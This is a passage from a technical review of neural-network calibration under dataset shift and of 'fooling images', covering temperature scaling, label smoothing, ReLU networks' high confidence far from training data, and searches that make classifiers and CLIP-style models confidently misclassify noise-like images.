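Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on familiar data doesn't usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues later found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet still had the best combination on the shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues compared correction methods, mostly on the same architecture, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. A temperature can remove the average error on clean images without changing how the logits respond to fog, but a different architecture can change that response.

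Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause because the amount of pretraining (initial training on a large general dataset) made little difference. They pretrained one ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, its ECE on ImageNet was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. This comparison used clean images, so it doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining under shift.

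Better calibration isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. Minderer and colleagues modelled a system that passes its least confident cases to a person at a fixed cost. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total cost as long as the system passed no more than 70% of cases to the person.

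### When underconfidence helps

Some more recent models start out underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three such models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, alongside a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of ImageNet images but had an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

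Dataset shift usually raises a model's confidence relative to its accuracy. This widens the gap between the two if the model was overconfident and narrows it if the model was underconfident. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Correcting underconfidence with temperature scaling can make a model more overconfident after a shift. Suppose a model is 70% confident but right 80% of the time, and scaling raises its confidence to 80% to match. If a shift then cuts accuracy to 65% without changing the logits, the scaled model is overconfident by 15 percentage points, compared with 5 without scaling.

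EVA followed this pattern on corrupted ImageNet images. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. For ConvNeXt, scaling improved calibration on the newly collected test set but worsened it on a much harder set of photographs. Even so, the newer models had a lower ECE after scaling than the older ones, including under severe shift. A developer who expects only mild changes in the data still has good reason to scale the newer models.

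This pattern didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same architectures had behaved differently on ImageNet, so architecture alone can't explain the earlier result. Hekler and colleagues attribute that result mainly to training, especially pretraining on huge collections of similar images, but they did not vary the training to test this. In the medical tests, the convolutional networks were also better calibrated than the transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues' results suggest.

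### Satellite images and graphs

Tests on satellite images gave worse results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into numerical features. Half of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and most of the rest from ordinary photographs. On clear images, both groups were about 84% accurate and had a mean ECE below 0.04. Simulated cloud made nearly every model overconfident and cut mean accuracy to 34% at medium strength and 15% at its heaviest.

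Temperature scaling made almost no difference. Under medium cloud, the mean ECE of the satellite-trained group was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The models were already well calibrated on clear images, so a temperature fitted on them had little to correct.

Among the satellite models, good calibration on clear images didn't predict good calibration under cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This conflicts with Minderer and colleagues' finding, although the models may have been too similarly calibrated on clear images for their ranking to be informative.

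Lehmann and colleagues suggest that confidence stayed high because the features from satellite-trained encoders changed less under corruption than those from the other encoders, so the classifier's input gave little indication of the corruption. Similarly, with the out-of-focus camera, accuracy fell but the logits did not change. The evidence is a correlation across a few encoders, and one encoder whose features barely changed was nevertheless the least overconfident.

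Ensembles were only partly helpful. For one encoder, averaging five classifiers lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest. This was a weaker test of ensembles than Ovadia and colleagues' because the five classifiers shared the same frozen encoder, which limits how much they can disagree. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Rejecting the least confident tenth of predictions, a common safeguard, stopped improving accuracy as the corruption became severe.

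Graph data allow a more exact account of what happens to the temperature. A graph neural network classifies items in a network by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analysed a simple two-class version that is calibrated on its original graph. If the logits on a new graph differ by t, then

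confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−κt))

The number κ depends on the shift. The model is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1, and a temperature of 1/κ restores calibration. For the out-of-focus camera, κ is 0.29, so the network would need a temperature of 3.4 on top of its original 2.16.

In Bahi's model, κ depends mainly on how often linked items belong to the same class. Suppose 80% of links in the original graph join items of the same class, and the distance between classes equals the width of the noise in the features. If the share falls to 60%, Bahi's formula gives a temperature of 3.6. If it rises to 90%, the temperature is 0.62 because the model has become underconfident, so no single temperature chosen in advance could suit both cases.

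Bahi then added noise to five real graphs. The temperature fitted on the original data lowered the ECE on four of them but raised it from 0.145 to 0.206 on the fifth. A temperature refitted with labels from the noisy data brought the ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five. A single temperature was enough to restore calibration in these tests, but choosing it required knowing the accuracy on the new data. Bahi tried to estimate that accuracy without labels. On one graph, the estimate was 81% when the true figure was 38%, and the resulting temperature raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.432.

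### Changing the training instead

Another approach is to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing does this by setting the target for the true class slightly below 100%. With two classes and the 5% smoothing that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the target is 97.5%. The loss on each example is then lowest when the logits differ by 3.7, and pushing them further apart increases it. Entropy regularisation adds a reward for spreading probability across the classes.

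Roschewitz and colleagues found that combining the two worked much better than either alone. Without later recalibration, networks trained from scratch this way had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. In two tasks, their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. This advantage over ordinary training largely disappeared once the networks were recalibrated.

Starting from a large pretrained model helped with every correction used, and further tests indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than model size. The satellite results show that pretraining on images from the same field is not enough by itself.

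In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) save a copy of the model early in training, when calibration is often best. They then restart training with a penalty for predictions that move too far from the saved model's. A second penalty depends on how close each example's features are to the typical features of each class in the saved model.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B, a language model released in 2024. They trained the model further on easy science questions and evaluated it on other question sets. On common-sense questions, their method reduced the ECE from 25.4% with ordinary training to 12.5% and slightly raised accuracy. On harder science questions, it reduced the ECE from 18.3% to 9.3% but also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6%.

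## Why networks give high confidence to unrecognisable images

Networks can give high confidence to images in which people can't recognise anything. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) calls these "fooling images" and shows that a simple search finds them in large numbers.

### Images found by search

Nguyen and colleagues tested LeNet on the handwritten digits of MNIST and AlexNet, a 2012 design, on ImageNet. Their search for fooling images resembles selective breeding. For each class, it stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. In each round it copies a stored image, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. If the copy gets higher confidence for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces that image, whether or not it looks like the class.

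Nguyen and colleagues ran the search on two kinds of image. In pixel images, every pixel changes independently, so the results look like television static. In patterned images, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces smooth shapes, symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already bred recognisable pictures this way, and the researchers had hoped to do the same.

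On MNIST, both kinds of image reached 99.99% confidence within 50 generations, and people could not recognise digits in them. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, pixel images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a confidence threshold could not have separated typical patterned images from real ones.

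Patterned images often contained a feature of their class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had orange on a watery blue. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relied more on local details than on an object's overall shape.

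The search did worst on dogs and cats. ImageNet has many breeds of both, so the network had more training images of these animals. The softmax may also have made the search harder, because an image must score high for one breed and low for all the similar ones.

### Retraining, averaging and transfer

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether adding fooling images to the training data would help. They gave the images their own class, trained a new network and searched for images that fooled it. On MNIST they repeated this over a series of 15 networks, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. The median confidence for newly found patterned images dropped to 72.5% for one network but was 99.15% for the last.

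On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class. It had learned to detect a style of image, so the retraining may not help against fooling images in another style.

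Averaging several networks didn't prevent fooling either. Nguyen and colleagues used the mean confidence of three networks with different designs to guide the search. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with a mean confidence of 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. A mean of 90% requires each of the three networks to give at least 70%. Ensembles often lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs that occur naturally, but this search kept the images on which the three networks agreed.

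Separately trained networks can agree in this way because they respond partly to the same features. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initialisation gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterned images made for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. For two MNIST networks, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a newer design, gave matching labels to 17 to 21% of the images, far above the 0.1% expected by chance.

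### Dividing up the whole input space

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that these networks are discriminative models. Such models estimate p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, but not p(x), how likely image x is to occur.

Training shapes the boundaries between classes only where there are examples, but the boundaries extend through the whole space of possible images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so that space holds about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images, while the training set has 60,000. The region the network assigns to a class can therefore be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image in that region and far from its boundaries may get high confidence without resembling any of those examples.

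A generative model, which estimates the joint probability of images and labels, could in principle detect a fooling image by assigning it a low probability, p(x). Nguyen and colleagues left this idea untested because generative models in 2014 couldn't handle ImageNet. Later evidence weakened the idea. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) cites findings that several powerful types of generative model also assign high likelihoods to images unlike their training data.

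The explanation is also incomplete. It shows why a discriminative model's confidence could be high far from the training data, but not why it wouldn't fall with distance instead.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence doesn't fade far from the training data in ReLU networks, a very common type. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. This divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the network's input.

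A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each one. Multiplying an input by a growing factor moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line can't re-enter a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the fastest-growing logit pulls away from the rest and the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes within a region.

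Suppose a network has two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.5 times the distance. The confidence is then 62% at distance 1 and 99.3% at distance 10. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the confidence reaches 99.3% at distance 20 instead, and any other fixed temperature also only changes the distance at which the confidence gets this high.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain fooling images. To test images within that range, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. On all four datasets they tried, more than 98% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. High confidence is therefore easy to reach in valid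 images too.

Radial basis function networks do not behave this way, because their logits depend on how close the input is to the training examples. As the input moves away from all of them, every logit approaches zero and the classes become equally probable.

### Remedies and what they guarantee

Hein and colleagues tried two changes to training. One adds noise images and penalises any confidence on them above the minimum, which is 0.1 with ten classes. The other searches around each noise image for the version that gets the highest confidence, then penalises the confidence on that version.

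| Mean confidence, CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary training | Noise | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered by a search | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on plain noise gave almost no protection against a search for noise images that the network classifies with high confidence. Training on the noise found by such a search did give protection without reducing accuracy, but it didn't change confidence on photographs of unfamiliar classes. Neither method guarantees low confidence, because the network is still a ReLU network. Scaling up noise by a median factor of 45 brought the confidence back to 99.9%.

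Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee by adding a simple model of p(x). They estimate how likely an input is under the training data and under a broad collection of other images, using sums of bell curves whose values are easy to control far from the data. The final prediction mixes the network's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by these two estimates. If the network's probabilities get a weight of 1% and the network assigns 100% to one of ten classes, the final confidence in that class is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.9%.

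Meinke and Hein prove that their classifier's confidence approaches the minimum as inputs move away from the training data. They also prove an upper limit on its confidence for every image within a set distance of a given one. This limit matters more for fooling images, because it covers any image a search could find within that distance. When they searched such neighbourhoods around noise images, each competing method they tested failed on at least one dataset. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) later combined both types of guarantee in another classifier.

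Other remedies address only distant inputs. A Bayesian network averages its predictions over a range of plausible weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, with two classes, averaging over the last layer's weights alone limits confidence far from the data. The uncertainty about the logit gap then grows with distance, as the gap itself does. If the gap's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 times the distance, confidence levels off at 84%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that this limit may not be the ideal 50%.

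In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the network's final features, so it outgrows the other logits, which grow only linearly, as inputs move far from the training data. They tested it on noise scaled up 10,000 times, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted over 99% of the noise, and networks with the extra class accepted none. A network trained on CIFAR-100 with the extra class still accepted 26% of more realistic unfamiliar images.

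Many newer networks, including transformers, contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the logits bounded. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer bounds the average output of an infinitely wide trained network, although the guarantee depends on how training proceeds. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that normalising a transformer's final representation bounds its output, but internal normalisation alone does not, because other connections carry unnormalised values past it.

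Bounded logits can still produce extreme confidence. With 1,000 classes, the largest logit needs to exceed each of the others by only 13.8 to give a confidence of 99.9%.

### Why good calibration doesn't prevent fooling

A network can have an ECE of zero and still be easy to fool, because fooling images make up almost none of the test data over which ECE is averaged. If one input in a million were a fooling image, these images could raise ECE from zero to at most 0.000001. But someone who chooses the network's inputs can make all of them fooling images.

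A network can have fairly low average confidence on random noise and still give high confidence to images found by a search. Hein and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 46% on random noise, but the mean rose to 100% after a search altered the noise.

Recalibration has little effect on fooling images that a network classifies with extreme confidence. In a network with two classes, temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.16 lowers a confidence of 99.99% only to 98.6%. A new search could also look for images that fool the recalibrated network.

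Searches can also make a network's confidence unreliable on recognisable images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attacks on four models that answer questions about images. The attacks left the answers unchanged but made the models' confidence worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Tests on newer models

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 tests on AlexNet and extended them to ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16. They also tried images in which fewer than 4% of the pixels differ from a black background.

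| Median confidence (%) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, original search | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| Same, after retraining | 83.97 | 60.05 | 75.42 |
| Pixel images, original search | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Pixel images, longer search | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| Same, after retraining | 99.72 | 2.60 | 99.95 |
| Near-blank images | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |
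| Same, after retraining and a longer search | 97.24 | 99.72 | 99.99 |

The longer search, with about six times as many attempts per class, raised AlexNet's median confidence for pixel images from 26% to nearly 100%. The low figure in 2014 was therefore mostly due to stopping the search too early. The drop to 11.7% after retraining was also measured with a search of the original length, so it may overstate how much retraining protects the network.

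ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with pixel images and near-blank images, even though Vision Transformers normalise their final representation. Retraining clearly helped in only one case, ResNet-50 with pixel images. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which is a weaker remedy than training a whole new network, as Nguyen and colleagues did on ImageNet.

Image-text models such as CLIP have a similar weakness. They turn a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and score how similar the lists are. Image search systems use this score to rank results, but it isn't a probability, so calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made single images that each match many captions. One scored higher than 99.9% of the real photographs from 25 ImageNet classes.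 Two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP, were vulnerable too.

Freiberger and colleagues linked the weakness to a systematic offset between CLIP's image and caption embeddings. When they reduced the offset, the same image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs, but an image made for the corrected model still outscored 63.2%.

*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) matched near-blank images, with under 1% of their values changed, against 1,000 possible targets. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, ranked the intended ImageNet caption first for 94.1% of the images. DINOv3, which learns from pictures without captions, ranked the intended class first for 85.8%. However, only 0.6% of the images made for OpenCLIP also worked on DINOv3, and in a smaller test on OpenCLIP, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1%.
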